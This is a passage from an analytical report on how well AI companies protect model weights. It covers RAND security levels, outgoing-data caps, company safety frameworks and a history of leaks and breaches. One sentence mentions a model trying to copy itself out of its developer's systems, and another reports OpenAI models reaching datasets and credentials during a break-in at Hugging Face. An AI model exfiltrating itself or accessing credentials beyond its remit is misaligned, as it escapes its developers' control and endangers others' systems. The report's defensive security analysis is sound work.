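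This is also a reason to be careful with RAND's word "infeasible". A score of 1 covers any chance of success from zero to 20 percent. If the true figure were 10 percent, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeded. Individual criminals may not try often, but there are many of them, and q<sub>theft</sub> for the whole group has to count all their attempts.

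Real attempts aren't independent. When all ten rely on the same flaw, they all fail if the company has already fixed it, so the overall chance is much closer to 5 percent than to 40. A company that catches one attempt can also strengthen its defences before the next. But attackers learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work.

An attacker's chances of getting past each independent layer of defence multiply, so adding layers makes theft harder. RAND recommends two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has an even chance of getting past each layer, the chance of getting past all of them is 25 percent with two layers, 6 percent with four and 0.4 percent with eight. This again assumes that the layers are independent, which they aren't if they all trust the same administrator.

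### Slowing the copy down

A cap on outgoing data, which Brundage proposed, sets a minimum time for copying the weights out over the network:

time = file size ÷ transfer rate

For a model of 1.4 TB, the size estimated earlier for Kimi K3, a cap of 10 MB per second gives:

1.4 trillion bytes ÷ 10 million bytes per second = 140,000 seconds, or about 39 hours

At 100 kB per second, the same file takes 14 million seconds, or about 162 days.

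A thief could finish the 39-hour transfer over a weekend, but the 162-day transfer would give the company more than five months to notice. If its security team had a 1 percent chance of noticing on any given day, about 98 percent of the faster transfers would finish undetected, compared with only about 20 percent of the slower ones.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression can shorten such transfers from months to days. A company should therefore set its cap assuming that a thief could use a much smaller file than the one the company stores.

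A cap on outgoing data limits theft even if no one knows how the attacker got in. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, no attacker can have stolen more than 10 GB. But the cap must also leave room for customers' answers. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so 100 kB per second can carry 25,000 tokens per second, enough for about 500 people at 50 tokens per second each. A service with a million people receiving answers at once would need 200 MB per second. A thief who could use that whole connection could take 1.4 TB in under two hours.

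In practice, customers would be using most of the connection, so the theft would take longer. Still, the calculation helps explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly inconvenience legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm the service. Both could be right about different services, since a company can set a very tight cap on a model that a few hundred researchers use internally, but not on a popular chatbot.

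*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a way to reduce the conflict. Ordinary text generally compresses much better than weights do, so a company could compress its model's answers and set a lower cap. Its most capable model could even send only very short answers to a weaker model outside the protected area, and the weaker model would write the full text for customers. This would add complexity, and it would work only if the weaker model could expand a short answer into a good long one.

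A network cap does not stop someone from walking out with a portable drive, so RAND's SL5 benchmark also limits how much data authorised staff can take out of the room.

### Reasons to doubt the scores

RAND's scores are expert judgements. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers. The researchers describe the result as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. They discarded opinions that known cases contradicted and held workshops where experts could challenge one another. A difference of one point between two routes may mean very little. The difference between an amateur, who has no routes above 60 percent, and an OC5 operation, which has 29, is harder to dismiss.

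The evidence behind the scores also leaves out undiscovered and undisclosed attacks. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of never became public. Even attacks that do become public can go undetected for a long time first. Nevo's example is the SolarWinds attack, which investigators attribute to a group working for Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers placed backdoors at 18,000 organisations, used them against more than 200, and went undetected for about 14 months.

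This is a serious problem for estimates of what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do, and RAND acknowledges that it has probably underestimated those abilities. It matters less for weaker attackers. Criminals are usually less able to hide an intrusion, and they often reveal what they have taken because they want money for it. RAND's analysis also assumes that the spies are foreign. Weights are much harder to protect if the company's own government might break in or send officials to demand them.

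AI may have changed how hard a theft is since 2024. RAND marked seven routes as likely to change very rapidly, including all five that are specific to AI. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects attackers to benefit sooner than defenders, because attackers can use a new tool right away while defenders often need to test it, get approval and install it across critical systems. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, agree that AI helps attackers find flaws, but want companies to use it to write safer code and audit systems on a large scale.

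Nobody has shown which effect is larger. If attackers are gaining, a lone hacker with a strong model might soon be able to do what RAND expected from ten professionals. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that models can already carry out real intrusions. RAND defines its levels by which attackers they stop, so measures that were enough for SL3 in 2024 might not be enough now. An analyst should ask when a company's defences were last tested, and against what, instead of relying on a checklist from 2024.

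A model can also try to copy itself out, which Thiergart and colleagues treat as a kind of insider threat. They think most defences against states would also help against this, but their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for it.

### The price of SL4 and SL5

In 2024, RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It didn't think off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It expected a company to need help from national security agencies.

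In 2025, Nevo, who led RAND's study, wrote that there was still no facility that could make full use of frontier AI and also defend it from the most capable states. He thinks stopping a determined state is extremely hard, but he considers partial protection worth paying for. He wanted the US government to start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, and then build full-scale ones at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The sites were meant to protect AI systems from the "overwhelming majority of threat actors" and give the country the option of SL5 if it needed it.

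Thiergart and colleagues published a more detailed draft plan in March 2026. They want AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Their protected network would have no outside connections. Each store of weights in it would sit in a single facility with a physical limit on outgoing data, and larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

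The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether long-distance links between sites can withstand state attackers. According to the draft, commercial AI chips fall short of what SL5 requires, partly because chip makers don't design their confidential computing to resist physical attacks. Changing the chips would take years, so companies that might want SL5 later need to start talking to manufacturers now.

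In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concluded that companies could already build SL5 data centres for running finished models, using proven technologies such as devices that let data flow in only one direction. These centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and very restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This assessment is more optimistic than RAND's 2024 verdict, but it covers a narrower task, and RAND was still urging others to begin detailed design and prototypes.

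SL4 is less demanding, but it still requires confidential computing. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step but wasn't ready for production. Two years later, the industry and government specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth among their priorities for AI security. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first, which reflects the view that no company can handle such threats alone. Several of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and could profit from the paper's recommendations, though the case for government help also has support from other sources.

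Official standards are also at an early stage. NIST's July 2026 draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, analyses threats and security gaps and gives basic recommendations. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes that standards begin with current best practice and work up to protection against sophisticated states. That order makes sense if most of the early benefit comes from keeping out weaker attackers.

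SL5 would be a poor fit for a company that serves millions of customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues design it mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, whose best models would be worth more in internal use than on sale. Such a company could keep its newest model on an isolated network and sell access to a less capable one under weaker protection. A model that a company is considering for public release is more likely to be one it would otherwise sell access to, so an estimate of q<sub>theft</sub> for that model should not assume SL5.

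## Checking how well AI companies protect their weights

An estimate of q<sub>theft</sub> for a real company depends on the quality of its security, which outsiders can't inspect directly. A company that described its defences in detail would be helping thieves. Anthropic, for example, removes some parts of its security goals before publishing them, partly for this reason. Outsiders have to rely on what companies promise, what independent experts think of them, and the incidents that become public.

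### What five companies promise

According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. In these documents, developers describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Most such efforts are voluntary, though a few governments have begun to make some of the practices legal requirements.

The table compares what five companies say about protecting weights. The grades in it are RAND's.

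| Company and document | Attackers it undertakes to stop | Attackers it excludes or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | "Most attackers", which under its May 2025 standard meant criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, and states using untargeted methods | States that single out the company, sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources |
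| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Names none, but lists the kinds of control it requires for models with "High" capabilities | Leaves this open, but would halt development at "Critical" capabilities until it had specified stronger controls |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Up to OC2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and up to OC3 or OC4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research | OC5 |
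| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Names none, but restricts access to high-risk models and protects them against hacking | Leaves this open, and qualifies protection of the most dangerous models by what is feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Motivated non-state actors | States, by implication |

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued four new versions of its policy between April and July 2026, so anyone using the table to make a decision should check for newer versions of the documents first.

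Companies promise different levels of security even for similar dangers. For a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, Google DeepMind recommends SL2, which should stop a capable hacker working alone. Anthropic's standard also covers organised crime and corporate espionage, which RAND would put at OC3. Google's weights may be no easier to steal, because these promises are minimums and a cautious company may set its minimum low. Google has run its own data centres for decades and may defend its models far better than its framework requires.

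None of the five companies promises to stop a top-priority operation by a leading state, so their own documents are largely consistent with Zuckerberg's view on that point. The documents are some evidence for a low q<sub>theft</sub> for criminals, if the companies do what they say.

### How Anthropic's promise has changed

Anthropic describes its security commitments in more detail than other AI companies do, which makes them easier to criticise. In May 2025, it adopted a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) when it released Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model needed them, but it couldn't rule that out. The security measures among them were meant to protect weights from non-state attackers.

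Anthropic had earlier described the controls it was planning. Access to the weights would be temporary and require approval from more than one person. The company would also put fake model weights on its systems to set off an alarm if anyone accessed them.

The same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". RAND's OC3 includes an insider with access, so a company could meet Anthropic's standard without meeting SL3.

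Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. The original policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company reasons that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

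Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a gap between what it recommends for the industry and what Anthropic plans to do itself. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. For the first kind, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses. For the second, it plans ambitious security research and close monitoring of its own AI development, but names no security level. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally.

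Even the recommendation is less demanding than it sounds. Anthropic wants developers of models that automate research to show that stolen weights wouldn't help even teams backed by top-tier states cause a catastrophe. But SL4 isn't meant to stop a state's top-priority operations, and Thiergart and colleagues think states would have strong incentives to steal this kind of model.

Anthropic's promise for its current models is also mostly about effort. Anthropic hopes and expects that its protections will keep weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts". It promises to keep them as rigorous as they are now, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This is reasonable, since nobody knows what attackers will be able to do, but it means that Anthropic could keep its promise even if its weights became easier to steal.

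Anthropic could also develop very capable AI models before it meets its main goal for securing its computer systems against weight theft. It thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. The company expects to have met most of its goals by the time such models arrive, but its dates allow for a gap of several months.

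There has been some progress on stronger protection. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and was planning to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. The prototype mainly tested how much such security would reduce productivity, and Anthropic put little work into the physical security that would also be needed.

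### Who checks the promises

AI companies mostly check their own security. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer approve the risk reports, which cover security and other risks. Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also request an outside review.

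These reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see a nearly complete report, and they publish their disagreements. But they assess the company's reasoning, and the policy doesn't require them to try to break into its systems. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but it explicitly does not cover the outcomes.

Employees may be a better check. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted report, and a security engineer who reads it would be well placed to notice if it exaggerated the defences. The company also promises not to use contracts to stop employees raising safety concerns in public.

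OpenAI includes regular third-party audits among its required controls. These could be more thorough than a review of a report, but if an audit stays private, outsiders learn little more than that it took place.

The law adds some pressure. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but this gives companies a reason to publish vague ones. For example, it would be hard to prove that Meta had failed to do what was commercially practicable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly addresses this by requiring signatories to specify the attackers they aim to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI signed the relevant chapter in 2025, but Meta refused to sign the code.

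### What independent experts think

The harshest general assessment comes from a July 2025 meeting in Washington, where the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that works on global risks, brought together about 50 people from government, industry and academia to discuss AI and cybersecurity. According to the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), participants worried that security at frontier companies lagged behind the growing strategic value of their weights. They thought many labs still had security closer to that of a university or a startup than to what protects nationally sensitive technology.

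Participants also worried that companies couldn't see enough of what was happening on their own systems, were slow to detect breaches, and sometimes learned of intrusions only from outsiders. Several thought that thieves could make dangerous use of a stolen model even if they couldn't train one themselves.

This is informed opinion, but it is hard to apply to any particular company. The report doesn't say which labs the participants had in mind or what they knew about them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, co-hosted and funded the event. The discussion also took place only two months after Anthropic introduced ASL-3, so it offers little evidence about the defences companies have built since.

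*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online essay, argues that Anthropic has probably not kept its promise to resist corporate espionage teams, and it counts teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon among them. These companies run data centres that host Anthropic's models. If the promise includes them, Anthropic has to protect its weights from people who control the machines the weights are on, which is extremely hard without mature confidential computing.

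The argument is a good example of what an outsider can do with public documents. Anyone can compare the promise with where the weights are, without inside knowledge of Anthropic's defences. But the conclusion depends on reading "corporate espionage teams" broadly enough to include a cloud provider stealing from its own customer. Someone who thinks the phrase means only ordinary commercial spies could accept the facts and reject the conclusion.

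### What intruders have actually taken

The best-known intrusions at frontier companies have involved know-how. In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told employees in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

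Starting in May 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Ding was meanwhile setting up an AI company in China. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

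Ding's case is strong evidence that a determined insider can get valuable secrets out of a company with very good security. Google found the earlier uploads only at the end of 2023, about a year and a half after they began. But Ding took documents, not model weights. Weights would have been much harder to copy unnoticed.

In April 2026, Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had reached it through a vendor's systems, and Anthropic said it was investigating. The users had access to the model but never had a copy of its weights, so Anthropic could cut them off. But they were still able to use a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, so weight security alone doesn't keep a capability contained.

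Other breaches made alarming headlines but exposed neither models nor the knowledge needed to build them. In November 2025, OpenAI told customers that a breach at Mixpanel, which supplied its web analytics, had exposed information about API users and some ChatGPT users (*What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident*, 2025). In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models accessed some internal datasets and credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

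### Fireworks and the incomplete models

The closest thing to a confirmed theft of weights happened at Fireworks AI, which doesn't develop frontier models. It runs models for more than 10,000 customers, including the coding company Cursor and the workplace software company Notion. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. On 24 October, intruders got in again through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines.

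On 9 November, Fireworks reported in an updated notice that the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Secrets are passwords and keys that let people or programs into other systems, so the intruders reached credentials, data and weights in a single incident.

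It isn't clear how useful the weights were. They may have come from half-trained models, which may still run well, or from finished models with some files missing, which may not run at all. Chinese news reports translated the phrase both ways, as "unfinished" weights in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) and as "incomplete" ones in *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). It is also unclear from the word "affected" whether the intruders copied the files. The models belonged to customers, many of whom use Fireworks to adapt open-weight models, so some of the weights may have been similar to files that anyone could download.

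The intruders reached some weights, but they probably weren't looking for them. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that was after money. Fireworks connected the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to AI models, resell it and leave the victim with the bill. Google's security researchers have seen such charges exceed $100,000 in a day. Criminals can sell stolen access immediately, without finding the hardware to run a model.

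### Does the lack of a confirmed theft mean weights are safe?

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, and no frontier developer appears to have confirmed one since. The Fireworks breach is a partial exception for weights in general, but none of the incidents above involved a finished frontier model.

How reassuring this is depends on whether a theft would have become public. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a probability p that a certain kind of attacker has already stolen a model, and a probability d that such a theft would be public by now. If nothing has come out, the analyst should revise the estimate to:

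p × (1 − d) ÷ [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p starts at 30 percent. For criminals who would try to sell or post the weights, d might be 80 percent, and the estimate falls to about 8 percent. For an intelligence service that would keep the theft secret, d might be 10 percent, and the estimate falls only to about 28 percent. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate why the lack of a confirmed theft is good evidence against theft by criminals who would reveal it, and almost no evidence against theft by spies.

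The incidents give several reasons to keep d low for quiet thieves. Google took a year and a half to find Ding's uploads. OpenAI knew about its forum intrusion for over a year before the public did. In its first notice, Fireworks reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to 林, and it corrected that a month later. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks first told Notion, on 2 November, about a small dataset that turned out to hold only synthetic test data. Four days later, Fireworks warned that the intruders might have reached real customer data, which turned out to include transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI.

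Companies don't always have to report a theft, either. California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a spy agency copied a model and used it quietly, the theft wouldn't meet that condition. The European code has signatories report serious security breaches, including the loss of weights, to regulators but not to the public.

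### Do frequent breaches mean weights will be taken?

Most of the break-ins at AI companies did not come close to reaching the weights, so they give only limited support to the view, held by Muffett and Andreessen among others, that the theft of frontier models is close to inevitable. Hundreds of employees need access to an internal forum, and a vendor needs access to its own system. A company can be careless with both and still keep its weights on machines that very few people can reach.

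The known cases are also too few to establish a rate. Four of the incidents above exposed something belonging to a frontier developer (the OpenAI forum, Ding's uploads, the unauthorised use of Mythos, and Mixpanel), but none exposed weights. If half of all such incidents led to the loss of weights, there would still be a one in 16 chance that none of these four did. The record fits a low rate of weight theft very well, but it can't rule out a fairly high one. It is also biased, because companies have more reason to hide the loss of their most valuable asset than a breach at a vendor.

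The incidents suggest where to look for weak points. Ding was an employee, the intruders who used Mythos came in through a vendor, and Fireworks' second breach began at a cloud provider. In each case, the company had given someone access or depended on someone else's security. An outsider estimating q<sub>theft</sub> should therefore ask who else holds a copy of the weights, including cloud companies and customers who run the model on their own machines. A developer with one closely guarded copy is much less exposed to theft than one with equally good internal security but copies at five hosts.

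How well a company protects its weights can change quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for securing data centres and the computing platforms inside them, because it was building more of its own data centres. Owning them should make Anthropic less dependent on other companies' security, but it also makes Anthropic responsible for guards, doors and hardware that its cloud providers used to look after.

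A developer deciding whether to publish its own model can go beyond this public evidence because it knows how many copies exist, who can read them, and how far the last team of hired attackers got before anyone noticed. If it argues that theft would make withholding the model pointless, outsiders can reasonably ask for an independent expert to check those facts.

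## Counting how often secret code and models have become public

A thief who keeps stolen weights private adds only one new holder. A closed model becomes available to everyone only if someone makes its weights public. The chance of this is q<sub>leak</sub> in the formula for added access. It is easier to estimate than q<sub>theft</sub>, because public leaks are easy to notice and software companies have had them for decades.

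### Deciding what to count

A base rate is the number of times something has happened divided by the number of chances it had to happen. For leaks, both numbers depend on what the analyst chooses to count, and reasonable choices give answers from "never" to "about once a year".

Companies lose source code much more often than weights, so counting the two together makes weights look easier to lose than they are. The choice of companies also matters, because a small startup is usually easier to rob than Google. Few people had much reason to steal a language model before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so including earlier years would add many opportunities for theft that nobody was trying to take.

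News reports often use "leak" for incidents in which nothing became public. For example, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) is about people who gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, reportedly by guessing where it was located. A count of public leaks should leave out that incident and the breach at Fireworks, since nobody appears to have posted weights after either.

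Early, old and partial copies are harder to classify. The image generator Stable Diffusion leaked on 4chan, an anonymous message board, shortly before its planned release, according to AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*. Its developer, Stability AI, published the model in August 2022, the same month as the planned release. This was a leak, but it isn't evidence about whether withholding a model stops it from spreading, because Stability AI was about to give the model away.

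### NovelAI and the stolen image model

NovelAI is a subscription service that writes stories and draws anime-style pictures. Its owner, a small American company called Anlatan, launched the image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later, an intruder broke into the company's code repositories, and within days people were sharing the model and its source code online.

Eight weeks later, Anlatan was still trying to get copies taken down. In a notice to the code-hosting site GitHub, Anlatan (2022) listed one repository that linked to the leaked software and 23 copies of that repository. The company had caught the user who posted it distributing "our model and development code" once before. The repositories' names included "lowvram", meaning a version for graphics cards with little memory, so somebody had evidently adapted the software for ordinary home computers.

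This is the clearest known case of an outsider stealing a model's weights and the weights then becoming public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights, which is hard to reconcile with this case unless the finding covers only leading models. NovelAI's generator was far from a leading model. It was a customised version of Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download, so the leak gave the public a better tool for drawing anime but few new kinds of capability.

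In 2026, a hacker broke into another small AI company, the music generator maker Suno, and exposed its source code and customer data, according to the OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026). That AI-written summary does not mention model weights.

### LLaMA and the approved researchers

Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights to academics, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories, and considered each application separately. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, someone posted a torrent of the model on 4chan on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests. A torrent lets people download a file from one another, so there is no central copy to delete.

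Nobody has publicly identified the uploader. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a statement from Meta that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". The uploader may have been an approved researcher, or someone who got the files by deceiving Meta or borrowing a researcher's access. A developer who goes by shawwn told The Verge that they had downloaded LLaMA from Facebook, not from 4chan. Nobody needed to break into the machines Meta trained the model on, because Meta was already sending the files out.

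Meta asked GitHub and other sites to remove copies, but this had little effect on the torrent. Three months later, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Zuckerberg that the leak had been predictable. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to stop them passing the model on, and whether it had considered giving them access through an API instead.

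LLaMA was close to the frontier but not at it. Meta reported that the largest version, with 65 billion parameters, was competitive with the best models that Google and DeepMind had publicly described. But 11 days after the leak, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was clearly better. LLaMA also lacked the extra training that had made ChatGPT good at following instructions.

### Miqu and the enthusiastic customer

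On 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unexplained language model on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. In most early tests, it matched or beat Mixtral, the best open model from the French company Mistral, and on one benchmark it beat everything except GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

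Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 to make it, and finished the main part of the training about four months before the leak. Mensch said Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly". He joked that the poster "might consider attribution", and didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the file.

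A count limited to exact weights would be too strict, because it would exclude this leak. The leaked copy was compressed, but it performed very well, and someone quickly converted it back to a full-size format. The conversion makes a model easier to retrain but can't restore the precision that compression removed. The copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a file came from, which may have helped Mistral trace the leak but didn't prevent it.

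RAND counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which a leading model irreversibly leaked, citing news reports about LLaMA and Miqu. "Arguably" seems right for Miqu, which was less capable than GPT-4, a model already ten months old. RAND's count can be right even though no theft of weights from a frontier developer has been confirmed, because Meta and Mistral had both given copies to outsiders and relied on them not to share.

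The copying of Unix that Muffett remembers also began with universities that had licensed the code. He bases his claim that guarding weights is pointless on the LLaMA leak, quoting Vice's remark that this was the first time a big technology company's proprietary model had leaked. Both examples are good evidence that a secret shared with many people will leak, but much weaker evidence that weights will leak when a company keeps them on its own machines.

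The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who hold a copy. If each holder independently has a 0.5 percent chance of posting the model within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent with 20 holders and over 99 percent with 1,000. The 0.5 percent is invented, but the figure would have to be very low for a model to be safe with 1,000 people. A developer considering sending weights to many vetted researchers should plan as though it were publishing the weights. Letting the researchers use the model through an API, as the senators suggested, avoids this problem.

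### Claude Code and the debugging file

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its popular programming tool. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a routine update included an internal debugging file that pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. The archive contained the tool's full source code, about 500,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files. A user named Chaofan Shou soon spotted the file, and within hours people had copied the code across GitHub. Anthropic demanded mass takedowns, but users still made more than 8,000 copies, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reported.

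Anthropic had exposed an early version of the same tool's code in February 2025. According to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026), it had also left close to 3,000 internal files publicly accessible days before the March 2026 leak, including a draft announcement of Mythos. Anthropic attributed the March leak to human error in packaging the release and said it was not a security breach.

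The leak did not expose Claude's weights. Claude Code is a harness, the software around a model that directs its use of other tools and sets some limits on what it does. It was one of the leading harnesses, so competitors could learn a good deal from the code. But the harness does nothing without access to Claude or a similar model. Outside developers had worked out parts of the code before the leak by studying the version Anthropic gives to users.

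A packaging mistake of this kind is much less likely to expose weights, because Anthropic has to send Claude Code to users' computers but not Claude itself. The archive is more worrying because it was on cloud storage that outsiders could reach once they knew the address, and a company could make the same mistake with a file of weights. Strict limits on where copies of the weights may be stored would make this less likely.

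### Leaks of other software

Microsoft's source code has become public several times. In February 2004, parts of the code for Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000 appeared online, and clues in the files suggested that they came from Mainsoft, a company that had licensed the code. In 2017, part of the Windows 10 code leaked from a programme through which Microsoft shares source code with its partners. In 2020, someone posted the code for Windows XP, which was then almost 19 years old.

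Outsiders have also broken in and published what they took. In October 2021, an anonymous 4chan user posted 125 GB of data from the video-streaming service Twitch, including its source code and records of its payments to streamers. The poster claimed to want more competition in video streaming. Twitch blamed a server configuration error.

In early 2022, a group called Lapsus$ published source code from Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft. It had demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source and stop restricting cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, says that calling Lapsus$ a group of teenagers is only a slight exaggeration. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) says the group got into Nvidia just by deceiving people, without secret software flaws.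 It also took the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees.

Ladish places Lapsus$ among the attackers that SL3 should stop. In February 2024, he made an informed guess that most AI labs were between SL2 and SL3. If he was right, at least some labs might have lost something to a group like this, so it is slightly reassuring that no lab is known to have lost weights to one. But Lapsus$ stole whatever it could reach, and weights are harder to reach than the code that thousands of engineers work on.

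The most damaging leak involved the US National Security Agency. In August 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools obtained from the agency and tried to auction others, but the auction attracted little money. In April 2017, the group gave away more tools, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. Less than a month later, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to lock computers in about 150 countries, even though Microsoft had already issued a fix. The agency had far more security expertise than any AI company and strong reasons to protect its tools, yet they still became public.

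The newest files in the Shadow Brokers' first release dated from 2013. If the thief took them that year, it waited about three years before publishing anything. Hacking tools can stay useful for that long if nobody fixes the flaws they exploit. Model weights go out of date faster, so a thief who waited three years would probably publish a model that free models had already surpassed.

### Secrets that states kept

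Chinese state hackers stole design data for the F-35 fighter by breaking into some of the less secure companies working on it and using that access to reach others. Ladish says the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property. China later built a similar-looking fighter, but the designs have never appeared online for other countries to use.

Chinese hackers also took about 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, in a breach that the agency discovered in 2015. The records included forms on which applicants for security clearances describe their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. Criminals would have paid well for them, but the thieves again seem to have kept them private.

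Two thefts of Microsoft source code allow a closer comparison because the owner and the kind of secret are the same. The Russian-linked group behind the SolarWinds attack downloaded some of the code for Microsoft's Azure and Exchange products, and nobody appears to have published it. Just over a year later, Lapsus$ stole code from Microsoft and posted it within days.

| Case | Who took or released it | Apparent motive | What became public |
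|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Unidentified intruder | Unknown | An image model and source code |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Unidentified person with a copy from Meta | Unknown | Full weights |
| Miqu, 2024 | Employee of a Mistral customer | Enthusiasm, according to Mistral | Compressed weights of an older model |
| Claude Code, 2025 and 2026 | Anthropic | None, an accident | Source code |
| Windows NT and 2000, 2004 | Unidentified, probably through a licensee | Unknown | Part of the source code |
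| Twitch, 2021 | Unidentified intruder | Said it wanted more competition | Source code and payment records |
| Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft, 2022 | Lapsus$ | Extortion and attention | Parts of each company's source code |
| NSA hacking tools, 2016–17 | Shadow Brokers, still unidentified | Asked for money, perhaps as a cover | Working tools |
| F-35 designs, from the 2000s | Chinese state hackers | Military advantage | Nothing |
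| US personnel records, 2015 | Chinese state hackers | Espionage | Nothing |
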